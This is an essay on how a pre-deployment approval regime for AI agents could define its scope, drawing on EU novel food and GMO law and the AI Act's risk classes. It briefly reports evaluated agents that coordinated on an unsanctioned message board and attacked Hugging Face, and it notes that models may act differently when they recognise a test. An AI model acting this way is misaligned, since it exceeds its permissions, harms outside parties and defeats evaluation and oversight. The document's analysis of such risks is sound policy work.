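# Defining which AI agents need approval before deployment: lessons from novel food and GMO regulation

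## What an approval list is and how it would apply to AI agents

Pre-deployment authorisation is permission that a company must obtain from a public authority before it puts a product into use or on the market. Governments require it for products such as new medicines, pesticides and airliners. Scholars, senators and AI executives have suggested extending it to artificial intelligence. Any such regime would now have to define which AI agents it covers. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human direction. The European Union has faced a similar question since the 1990s with novel foods (roughly, foods that Europeans hardly ate before May 1997) and genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Both food regimes are based on a positive list, which sets out the products that companies may sell. If a regime covers a product, companies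 may not sell it unless it is on the list.

### From application to listing

On 30 July 2019 Nutri'Earth, a company in northern France, asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for permission to sell a powder made from yellow mealworms, the larvae of a darkling beetle. The company heats and grinds the larvae and treats the powder with ultraviolet light, which raises its vitamin D content. It wanted to use the powder in bread, cakes, pasta products, processed potato products, cheese and fruit compotes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/89* (2025) gives the history of the application. In May 2020 the Commission passed the file to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses food risks. In March 2023 EFSA concluded that the powder was safe in the proposed foods at the proposed levels, and warned that people allergic to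 crustaceans or dust mites might react to it.

EFSA cannot authorise a food. The Commission drafted a legal act and put it to a committee of national representatives, who approved it by qualified majority on 20 November 2024 (Agence Europe, *European Commission authorises marketing of insect meal*, 2025). Two political groups in the European Parliament tried to object and failed. The Commission adopted the act in January 2025, and the powder joined the Union list, the EU's positive list of novel foods, on 10 February 2025, five and a half years after the application.

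The entry is precise. Bread and cakes may contain up to 4 grams of the powder per 100 grams, and cheese up to 1 gram. The label must carry a prescribed name and an allergy warning. A specification fixes the composition, such as 50 to 55 per cent crude protein, and limits lead, mould toxins and bacteria. The larvae must fast for at least 24 hours before drying. Until 10 February 2030, only Nutri'Earth may sell the powder, unless a competitor gets authorisation using its own data or Nutri'Earth agrees to share its data.

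The Commission therefore did not approve mealworms in general. Its entry does not cover the same powder in sausages, and other forms of the insect needed their own assessments. EFSA's panel on novel foods assessed frozen, dried and powdered larvae in *Safety of frozen and dried forms of whole yellow mealworm* (2025). Ten months later, it assessed an oil pressed from the larvae in *Safety of UV-treated oil from yellow mealworm* (2025).

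### Trigger and listing

The mealworm entry is an example of a listing, the part of the regime that specifies exactly what a company may sell and on what conditions. An earlier legal test, called the trigger, determined whether the powder needed approval at all.

*Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015), the European Union's current novel food law, requires approval for a food that meets two conditions, as mealworm powder easily does. First, people in the Union did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, when the first novel food law took effect. Second, it falls into at least one of ten categories, which include food from animals (except traditionally bred animals that Europeans have long eaten safely), food from cell cultures, and food from a new production process that significantly changes its composition.

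Companies apply this test to their own products. A company that is unsure must consult the member state where it first intends to sell, and the Commission can also rule on a particular food. The resulting status ruling covers only whether the law applies, and any safety assessment comes later.

L-theanine is an amino acid found in tea. According to the trade publication NutraIngredients' *Supplements 101*, L-theanine extracted from green tea is not a novel food, but L-theanine made by chemical synthesis or microbial fermentation is. The synthesized and fermented versions therefore need the Commission's permission, even though the molecule may be identical and a buyer could not see the difference, because a new process can leave different impurities that could affect safety.

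Companies can easily confuse two official documents, one for each boundary. The Union list is binding and records which novel foods the Commission has authorised. The Novel Food Status Catalogue is a non-binding and incomplete guide to which ingredients are novel. Nobody may sell a novel food that is missing from the Union list, but if an ingredient is missing from the catalogue, the company still has to work out for itself whether it is novel.

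The trigger and the listing are worth keeping apart because they go wrong in different ways. When a company misreads the trigger, or the legislature draws it too narrowly, a product reaches the market without being assessed, and the authorities may not learn of it until an inspector or a rival complains. The problem with a listing that is too narrow is more visible, because the company must file a new application for each variation. If the listing is too broad, it lets through uses that nobody assessed.

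Debates about which AI agents to regulate usually concern the trigger for requiring approval. A regulator would also need a principled way to decide what each listing covers. If it approved an agent that screens job applicants, it would have to say whether the approval covered only one version of the underlying model or its successors too, which tools the agent could use, and whether a different employer could deploy it with different instructions.

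### The two European food regimes

Under the EU's first novel food law, from 1997, a company applied in the country where it first planned to sell. That country made an initial assessment, and if other countries objected, the matter moved to the European level, so the assessment often happened twice. A 2015 regulation replaced that law from 1 January 2018 and centralised the procedure. Applications now go to the Commission. EFSA assesses safety when the Commission asks it to, with a nominal limit of nine months, which it can extend when it needs more data. The Commission then has seven months to put a draft to the committee of national representatives. If there is no majority for or against the draft, the Commission cannot simply adopt it. Traditional foods from outside the EU have a lighter route if a significant number of people in at least one country have eaten them for 25 years or more.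 The applicant notifies the Commission, and the food goes on the list unless EFSA or a member state raises a reasoned safety objection within four months.

GMO law classifies organisms by how they were made. The European Union's Directive 2001/18 defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been "altered in a way that does not occur naturally". Its annexes list techniques that produce a GMO, techniques that don't, and techniques that do but are exempt. Anyone who wants to market a GMO must notify the authority of one member state, which has 90 days to write an assessment. Other member states and the Commission then have 60 days to object. If nobody does, the national authority gives written consent for at most ten years; if an objection stands, the decision moves to the European level. Using the same GMO for a different purpose requires a separate notification.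 The 1997 novel food law at first covered food from GMOs, but the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) now covers both food and animal feed from GMOs. Under this regulation, the applicant applies through a national authority, EFSA assesses the application, and the Commission drafts a decision for a committee of member states. Authorisations last ten years, can be renewed, and are listed in a public register. The applicant must also supply a method for detecting the modification, so that inspectors can find it in the food.

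In both regimes, scientists assess the risks and political bodies decide whether to approve. The Commission may consider "other legitimate factors" as well as the scientific opinion, which allows a refusal or a long pause even when EFSA has found no risk.

### What an AI agent is, and why it is hard to class

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Anthropic told Claude to stock things employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted the stock to demand. But it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. By the end of the month the business had lost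 money. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

This example meets every part of the definition. The system had a goal (profit), took a long series of steps towards it, could change things in the world, and made purchases without anyone approving each one. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one is not an agent in this sense, though both may run on the same model.

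That last fact causes the classification problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories of deployment and concludes that the vast majority share one basic design, a large language model that calls on external tools. But their legal position differs a good deal. An agent that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, meaning one whose use or product type brings extra duties. A customer service agent usually has to meet only the Act's transparency rules, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. An accounting agent is high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness, but not if it just processes invoices. The Act does not define "agent".

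A general-purpose office agent with access to a firm's email, calendar and files might answer customers on Monday and, on a manager's instruction, pick the best five of forty job applications on Tuesday. The software is the same on both days, and the vendor may never learn about the second task. If the trigger depends on use, that one instruction makes the agent subject to approval. A trigger that depends on capability avoids this, since the agent could read and rank documents all along. But almost any general-purpose agent can do that, so the class could cover nearly all of them. The regulator could narrow it by looking at permissions, such as whether the agent can send payments or run code, but the customer often controls these.

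Food has a milder version of the same trouble. Nothing physically stops a sausage maker from using mealworm powder, but doing so means changing a recipe and printing a label, and both leave evidence for an inspector to find. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on similar unstated assumptions about software: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each human actor has a clear role. They think these assumptions work tolerably well for conventional AI but become unreliable for agents. The office agent example suggests they are right about at least the first assumption.

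### Duties are not approval

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule that a regulator must approve an AI agent before it goes on sale, though sector rules, such as those for medical devices, can still apply. The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a rule.

The Act attaches duties to high-risk systems, which it identifies by product type or by a list of eight areas of use. Before marketing such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself, while for some products an independent certification body takes part. No public authority has to approve the system. The duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

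Duties and approval differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. Under novel food law the product stays off the market, and NutraIngredients notes that companies get no provisional permission while they wait. Under the AI Act the product goes on sale and stays on sale until someone intervenes. The burden of proof also differs. The European Union's 2003 regulation on GM food allows authorisation only if the applicant has "adequately and sufficiently demonstrated" that the food meets the safety requirements. A provider under the AI Act must also be able to show that its system complies, but it can sell the system in the meantime.

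Mistakes about which agents are covered have more serious consequences under an approval regime than under a list of duties. If a provider wrongly concludes that a list of duties doesn't cover its agent, it skips some documentation and testing, which an authority can order it to complete. Under an approval regime, the same mistake makes every sale illegal. A provider whose agent is wrongly included has extra paperwork under a list of duties, but under an approval regime it cannot sell its agent without approval. The AI Act's list of uses may therefore be precise enough for its current purpose but too rough to determine which agents need approval.

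In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", a disclaimer that *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, singles out as critical. The disclaimer was aimed at a comparison some administration officials had made earlier between the plan and an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it in the United States.

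The comparison predates this administration. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body to license both sophisticated general-purpose models and models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. None of these proposals became law. Altman's would require a license based on what a model can do, while the senators' would base the requirement partly on that and partly on how people use the model.

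### Three positions and what divides them

The disagreement has since settled into three positions. Some would require approval for application classes, which group agents by what they are used for, such as screening job applicants. Others would require it for capability classes, which group agents by what they are able or permitted to do, whatever the use. A third group would not sort agents in advance, and would rely on general duties, monitoring and liability once agents are in use. People in this group may only doubt that anyone can draw the line well enough to base a ban on it, and need not think agents are safe.

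Much of the argument depends on whether companies, regulators and courts can use a trigger to reach the same answer about the same product, and keep doing so when companies redesign products to avoid approval. The food regimes are a useful test because their triggers, which include a date, ten categories and a list of laboratory techniques, seem far more definite than "agent" or "capability". Even so, L-theanine has been classified both as needing approval and as not needing it.

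A long delay would hurt an AI agent more than a novel food. Mealworm powder was much the same product in 2025 as in 2019, so Nutri'Earth lost sales and time but could still sell what it had applied to sell. Over the same years OpenAI went from GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph, to GPT-4 and its successors. An AI agent that waited that long would be worthless by the time it was approved, and the safety evidence behind it might be too. The wait may also prevent harm, but that is hard to count, since a harmful product that never reached the market leaves no record of injuries.

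Under the European Union's 2015 regulation, the Commission has little power to revise the class of foods that need approval, even if experience shows that the class was wrong. It can add foods to the Union list of approved foods, remove them or change their conditions, and it can decide whether a single food is novel. But the only part of the class's definition it can change is the definition of engineered nanomaterials. Parliament and the member states' governments have to amend the law to change the rest, and when they did so in 2015 they kept the 1997 date. A similar regime for AI agents would let the regulator approve agents one at a time but not exempt a whole kind of agent that had turned out to be harmless.

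## The case for classifying agents by what they are used for

People who favour classifying agents by use argue that the same software does different amounts of harm in different jobs. An agent that summarises documents will sometimes leave out something important. Someone reading its summary of a football report may miss a goal, while an official reading its summary of an asylum application may never learn that the applicant was tortured. The model, tools and error rate could be identical in both cases, so a regulator that looked only at what the agent can do would have no reason to treat the two uses differently.

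Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, make this argument about generative AI, the technology behind today's agents. A single model can help an employer choose between applicants, which risks discrimination; write a children's story, which risks unsuitable material; draft a legal document, which risks invented content and leaked client information; or fix computer code, which risks security holes. Rules for the model itself can address only what these uses share, which tends to be technical properties such as the computing power used in training. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but they are poor guides to harm. Wang and Barocas describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

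Classifying agents by use also lets governments rely on existing regulators. Long before ChatGPT, regulators applied sector rules to software that made predictions about people in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. An equality body that has handled hiring complaints for decades knows how to recognize unfair selection and which records to request from an employer. A new agency for AI agents would have to build this expertise in every sector at once.

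A use is also easier to describe and to test. A regulator can establish that an agent ranks job applicants without running a benchmark, and that description stays the same as models improve, whereas a capability threshold may need redrawing. When a system has one task, Wang and Barocas argue, evaluators know what it should achieve and what inputs it will receive, and they can repeat each other's tests. General-purpose models lack these advantages. An approval authority needs a question it can answer. EFSA, for example, assessed mealworm powder in named foods at set levels. An authority could likewise find out how accurately and fairly an agent ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, but it would struggle to determine whether the agent is safe in general.

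Wang and Barocas want rules to target uses and their effects, and to cover everyone involved in a use as well as the AI system. They do not go as far as recommending approval, and ordinary duties and liability could meet these aims. Their argument therefore supports classifying agents by application but leaves open whether any class should need approval.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by use

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to sort AI by use. Article 6 contains its classification rules, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

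A product must first be an AI system, which the Act defines broadly enough to include agents. It can then be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to check the product. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it may count as a safety component because a fault could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide.

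Article 6(2) matters more for office agents. It refers to Annex III, which lists particular uses within each of the Act's eight areas. A system that works in one of these areas but has none of the listed uses is not high-risk under Article 6(2). The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. The table shows how fine the list's distinctions are, with examples mostly from the Commission's draft and Freshfields.

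| Area in Annex III | A use on the list | A similar use that normally falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Matching a fugitive's gait against CCTV footage | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity | Software that only optimises how the network runs |
| Education and vocational training | Marking that leads to a qualification | Practice exercises with feedback |
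| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Turning attendance records into a report |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence for the police | An accounting firm's own money-laundering checks |
| Migration and border control | Helping officials examine visa applications | Verifying travel documents |
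| Justice and elections | Helping a judge apply the law to a case | A law firm's review of a client's contracts |

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for it, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider makes this assessment before the system goes on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Adding a human reviewer does not change the class, because the purpose stays the same. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and meeting it does not exempt a provider from the others.

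A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk class through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
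- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. An AI system that files visa documents into fixed folders can pass, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the label influences the official who reads them. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparation. No system passes if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. For example, the Commission says that software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might qualify under the third condition, but not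 if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, and nobody separately assesses whether it is harmless. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the provider, order corrections, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

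The AI Act's register gives inspectors a list of the systems whose providers have claimed an exemption. This is an advantage over novel food law, under which companies also classify their own products. But a provider that concludes its system has no listed use at all does not register it, so if the provider is wrong, inspectors have to find the mistake some other way.

### What the Commission has written about agents

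Companies have had to work with this scheme without much official help. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described the guidelines as a draft after the EU changed the Act's deadlines that summer, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. In November, the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside advisers, discussed agents as a possible topic for its work, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

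The draft mentions agents only briefly, but two of its rules would affect them significantly. Under the first, the Commission would treat several parts as one system if together they influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly extends this to agents that work through linked actions. A provider could not split a recruitment agent into separate modules for reading CVs, extracting qualifications and sorting the results, and then claim an exemption for each. A part could keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not shape the decision.

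The other rule concerns general-purpose systems. If a vendor presents its agent as useful for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the vendor's examples or advertising promoted it. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity, since it was previously unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by describing its agent's purpose differently.

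Under this rule, the office agent that a manager asks to pick job applicants was high-risk from the day it went on sale if its vendor sold it as an assistant for everything. But classification then depends partly on what the agent can do, because the rule presumes every feasible use that the vendor has not ruled out. Such a test of use comes close to a test of capability, and would also cover most general-purpose agents. If agents classified this way needed approval, a vendor could not sell a general-purpose agent until an authority had considered every listed use it might serve, or until the vendor had convincingly excluded those uses.

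None of this is being tried in practice yet. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the member states gave final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

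One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, traces the history. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The legislature could describe a use in a few lines, but working out how to show that a system is good enough for that use has taken more than three years so far.

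### How clear the classes are in practice

In March 2023, before the Act was final, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit in Munich, made the best-known attempt to measure how well the categories work. It tried to sort 106 AI systems for business functions into the draft law's risk classes. The institute classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40 per cent or so, which meant the high-risk share could have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent. The doubtful cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

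The percentages come from one organisation's reading of one sample, so they are weak evidence about AI in general. Since then, legislators have rewritten parts of the classification and settled the final form of the Article 6(3) exemption, and the Commission's draft now covers many of the difficult cases. But the part of that draft on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages, which suggests that the short descriptions in the law were not enough. The institute's sample also predates the current generation of agents, and the systems in it had fairly settled purposes, which should have made them easier to classify.

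Classifying agents by use becomes harder when a company can change what an agent does without replacing it. Suppose a warehouse company uses an agent to teach new staff its safety procedures by answering questions, setting practice quizzes and explaining mistakes. On Freshfields' reading of the draft, systems that give learners continuing feedback are generally not high-risk, while those whose marks lead to a grade or qualification typically are. So the agent may change class if the company adds a final test that leads to a formal certificate. If a manager then asks it which trainees to keep on after their probation, it is helping to decide on dismissals, a listed use in employment. If the company switches on a feature that reads boredom from trainees' faces, it may be breaking the law, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Inferring boredom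 from what trainees type would not count, because the Commission does not regard the content of a text as biometric data.

A legal agent that reads leases raises a different problem, because its class can change while its task stays the same. A law firm might use it to extract the rent, notice period and repair obligations from a client's leases, which is not a listed use. If a court uses it to help interpret the same lease in a dispute, that use is listed because the agent is assisting a judicial authority. A landlord might also use it to judge whether a prospective tenant can afford the rent. That looks like an assessment of creditworthiness, which is listed if the tenant is a person but not if the tenant is a company, even though the calculation is the same. Sole traders count as people, but the Commission's draft would exclude a small business owner's credit score if it is based only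 on the business's data.

Each of these distinctions is reasonable. If a court misreads a lease, someone can lose their home by order of the state, whereas a law firm that misreads one usually loses a client. But whoever classifies the agent needs to know who is using it, on whom, and what happens to the answer. Providers of conventional software often know this because they built the product for one purpose. Many of the agents that Nannini and colleagues sorted also have a declared job, such as recruitment or invoice processing, and application classes should work tolerably well for those. Classification is harder for agents sold as general assistants and agents that choose their own intermediate steps. If a landlord asks the lease agent to "handle the renewals", it might look into a tenant's finances along the way, a high-risk use that neither the provider nor the landlord chose.

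The provider's intention is also a weak test where nobody intends the harm. Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote. In *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), its response to the draft, the European Partnership for Democracy argues that requiring intention makes it very difficult to classify almost any application as high-risk. Even targeting political advertisements at narrow groups of voters hardly fits. A general assistant that nudged millions of voters because of a quirk in its training would fit even less well.

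### When the user chooses the use

Supporters of application classes have several replies to the problem that users decide what an agent does. The simplest is to make providers restrict their products. A provider that does not want to meet the high-risk duties can exclude recruitment in its instructions, contracts and advertising, and can train or program the agent to refuse it. The Commission's draft rewards providers who do this consistently. But an agent can refuse only the tasks it recognises, and it may not recognise recruitment when a manager asks for forty documents "in order of how well they match this description". Restrictions on use have failed with physical products too. American regulators allowed StarLink maize only for purposes such as animal feed, but it turned up in human food.

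Another reply is to place the duties on the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, since it knows what the agent is doing. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent staff to oversee it. A deployer that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk also takes over the provider's duties. The manager who used a restricted office agent to rank applicants could therefore make the company responsible for the full set of documentation and testing. It is unclear whether a single typed instruction is enough, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the point.

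Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that deployers have enough responsibility. Deployers decide which tools an agent can use, what it has permission to do and where it runs, yet the Act imposes comparatively few duties on them. Under the Digital Omnibus, when a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But this obligation does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. This exclusion, which also keeps the original provider out of the high-risk class, can leave the customer with a provider's duties but without the information needed to fulfil them. A small employer in that position would probably not know that it had any duties.

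*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a more radical reply, which is to approve each deployment separately instead of approving a product or a model. An employer that wanted an agent to rank applicants would need permission to use that agent for that task. This fits the argument from context better than the AI Act does, because the authority would look at the actual setting instead of guessing it from sales materials. Wang and Barocas also point out that the same model can behave very differently depending on how a customer instructs and adapts it. An authority would therefore learn more from testing the finished arrangement than from testing the model.

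The AI Act contains two partial precedents. Police need authorisation for some searches that use biometric identification on recorded footage, whatever checks the software has already been through. Certain deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it and send the result to the authority, but they do not have to wait for an answer. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027, and that the obligation begins on 2 December 2027. The obligation mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to make the assessment.

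If every high-risk deployment needed approval, a thousand employers using the same product would each have to apply, instead of its provider applying once. An authority could reduce the number of applications by approving similar deployments together, but it would have to decide how similar they need to be, such as whether an agent approved to rank applicants for warehouse jobs may also rank applicants for nursing jobs.

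## The case for classifying agents by what they can do

If an authority assessed the agent itself, it would not need to decide which deployments resemble each other. People who favour capability classes support this approach because a general-purpose agent has the same abilities in every job. An agent that can find the weak point in a hospital's network for the hospital's security team can also find it for a blackmailer, even if the vendor's terms forbid blackmail.

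Harms like this are hard to cover with a list of lawful uses like Annex III, which classifies systems by the provider's intended purpose. No provider markets an agent for breaking into hospitals, so an agent's marketing will not make it high-risk on that ground.

An agent can also do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). An approval rule based on ability could have covered those agents, but only if it also applied to use inside the company.

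Classifying agents by capability would also save work, because one assessment of an agent's abilities could serve every employer that uses it, and only a few companies train the most capable models.

The argument is much weaker for some other harms. Whether an agent ranks women below men for warehouse jobs depends heavily on the employer's criteria and data, and a test of general ability would not reveal it. Capability classes suit harms such as hacking, where the agent supplies a skill the wrongdoer lacks. An employer already has the power to hire unfairly, so the setting matters more than the agent's general ability.

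### Five ways to measure ability

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act already relies on it for general-purpose models, separately from its list of high-risk uses. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but doesn't need approval. Ten thousand chips that each performed a thousand trillion operations a second would pass the threshold in under twelve days.

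A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, which helps a regime that has to act early. But compute is an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Better training methods produce more ability from the same number of operations, and developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one. A compute threshold also leaves out the tools that turn a model into an agent.

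**Tested dangerous capabilities** are a more direct measure of risk. Several leading developers have written safety frameworks that list harms, the level of ability that would make each one much more likely, and the safeguards the company commits to if a model reaches that level. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, one such level is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Testers look for these abilities with hacking exercises, expert questions and trials that compare people working with and without the model.

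These tests can affect what a company sells. Anthropic said its model Mythos was too dangerous for public release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). But each company writes its own thresholds and judges its own results. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. It may also behave differently if it recognises the test, a problem that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects to get worse.

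**Task length** is easier to compare across models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt them. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

Long tasks require planning and recovery from mistakes, so the time horizon reflects abilities that matter for agents in particular. But it is a poor guide to danger. An agent may do the equivalent of a week's work on a literature review without harming anyone, while another can delete a company's customer database with a single command. Succeeding half the time is also too unreliable for anyone who depends on the agent, but good enough for an attacker who can try again. Because time horizons have been doubling within months, a limit set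 in hours would soon cover most new agents.

**Degree of autonomy** describes how much an agent does before a person has to agree. At the low end, the agent drafts an email and a person sends it. An agent with more autonomy sends the email once someone clicks "approve", and one with still more sends it immediately and leaves a log for someone to read later. The degree of autonomy therefore affects whether a person can catch a mistake in time. Anthropic's vending machine agent would probably not have bought live fish if a person had had to confirm each order. But confirmation may be a weak check, since someone who has clicked "approve" two hundred times in a day has probably stopped reading. Autonomy also differs from ability, so a highly capable agent that asks first may be more dangerous than an incompetent one that works unsupervised.

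**Permissions** are the tools, accounts and data that an agent can use, such as a company's bank account or a computer on which it can run code. An inspector can check them without estimating how clever the agent is, and some of them limit losses. An agent can't spend more than €50 with a prepaid card that holds €50. But some permissions give an agent others indirectly. An agent that can run code and reach the internet might buy things with card details saved in a browser, even though nobody gave it a payment tool. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did things that nobody had permitted.

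The measures differ in when a regulator could use them and in who can change the answer afterwards.

| Measure | When it first becomes available | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plan | Anyone able to train the model further |
| Tested dangerous capabilities | During or after training | Customers who add better tools or instructions |
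| Task length | After training, with tools attached | Customers who add better tools or instructions |
| Degree of autonomy | When someone sets up the agent | The customer, often with one setting |
| Permissions | When someone sets up the agent | The customer, or an agent that finds a way round them |

Autonomy and permissions describe the agent most directly, but they are the hardest to settle before it goes on sale. A vendor could partly solve this by building in a limit that customers cannot raise, such as requiring a person to confirm any payment above €50. The authority could then classify the agent by that limit and let customers choose any setting within it.

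### Approving models like drugs

Proposals to license the most capable models usually borrow from an existing regulator. The fullest recent treatment, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), uses three American ones. The FDA follows a drug from preclinical research through human trials to monitoring after it goes on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor, another to run it, and features that prevent accidents.

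Under such a regime, an AI developer could need up to three permissions: to train a model, to release its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned, which let others run it themselves), and to sell access to it over the internet. The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, before development began. Mark and Scher think the regime would probably survive in court if Congress passed a law to authorise it, though they do not specifically endorse making it a priority. They are less sure that an agency's rule-making procedures could keep up with AI, and they leave future policymakers to debate what would bring a model under the regime (the "exact hooks").

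Drug law does not provide the missing trigger. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, after trials show that it helps patients with those conditions enough to justify its side effects. A general-purpose agent has no comparable intended use. An authority could ask whether the agent exceeds some level of dangerous ability, but it would then be considering only harm. It could instead weigh harms against benefits for each use, but that would bring back application classes.

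In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht argues that comparing AI to products is a mistake. The general knowledge and ability to explain that make an advanced model a good tutor for children could also help a criminal. Nobody can remove the harm and keep the benefit, so a regulator has to trade them off. Leicht thinks product rules have no good way to do this, and that each interest group will instead press for restrictions against the harm it knows best. Drug regulators do weigh benefits against harms, but their task is easier because the same patient usually receives both.

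Leicht has two further objections to product law. It divides responsibility between a developer who advertises a purpose and a user who follows or ignores it, which doesn't work for an agent that serves many people at once or acts on vague instructions. It also misses harms that build up across many products. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, as some researchers believe, no review of the first iPhone would have prevented it.

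These arguments count against classifying agents by application, but they don't support approving agents by ability. Leicht wants policy to address the companies that build AI and who controls the data, computing power and models. That could mean transparency duties for large developers, private auditing and more work on keeping AI systems under control. Leicht accepts that this approach will allow some scams and job losses that product rules might have prevented.

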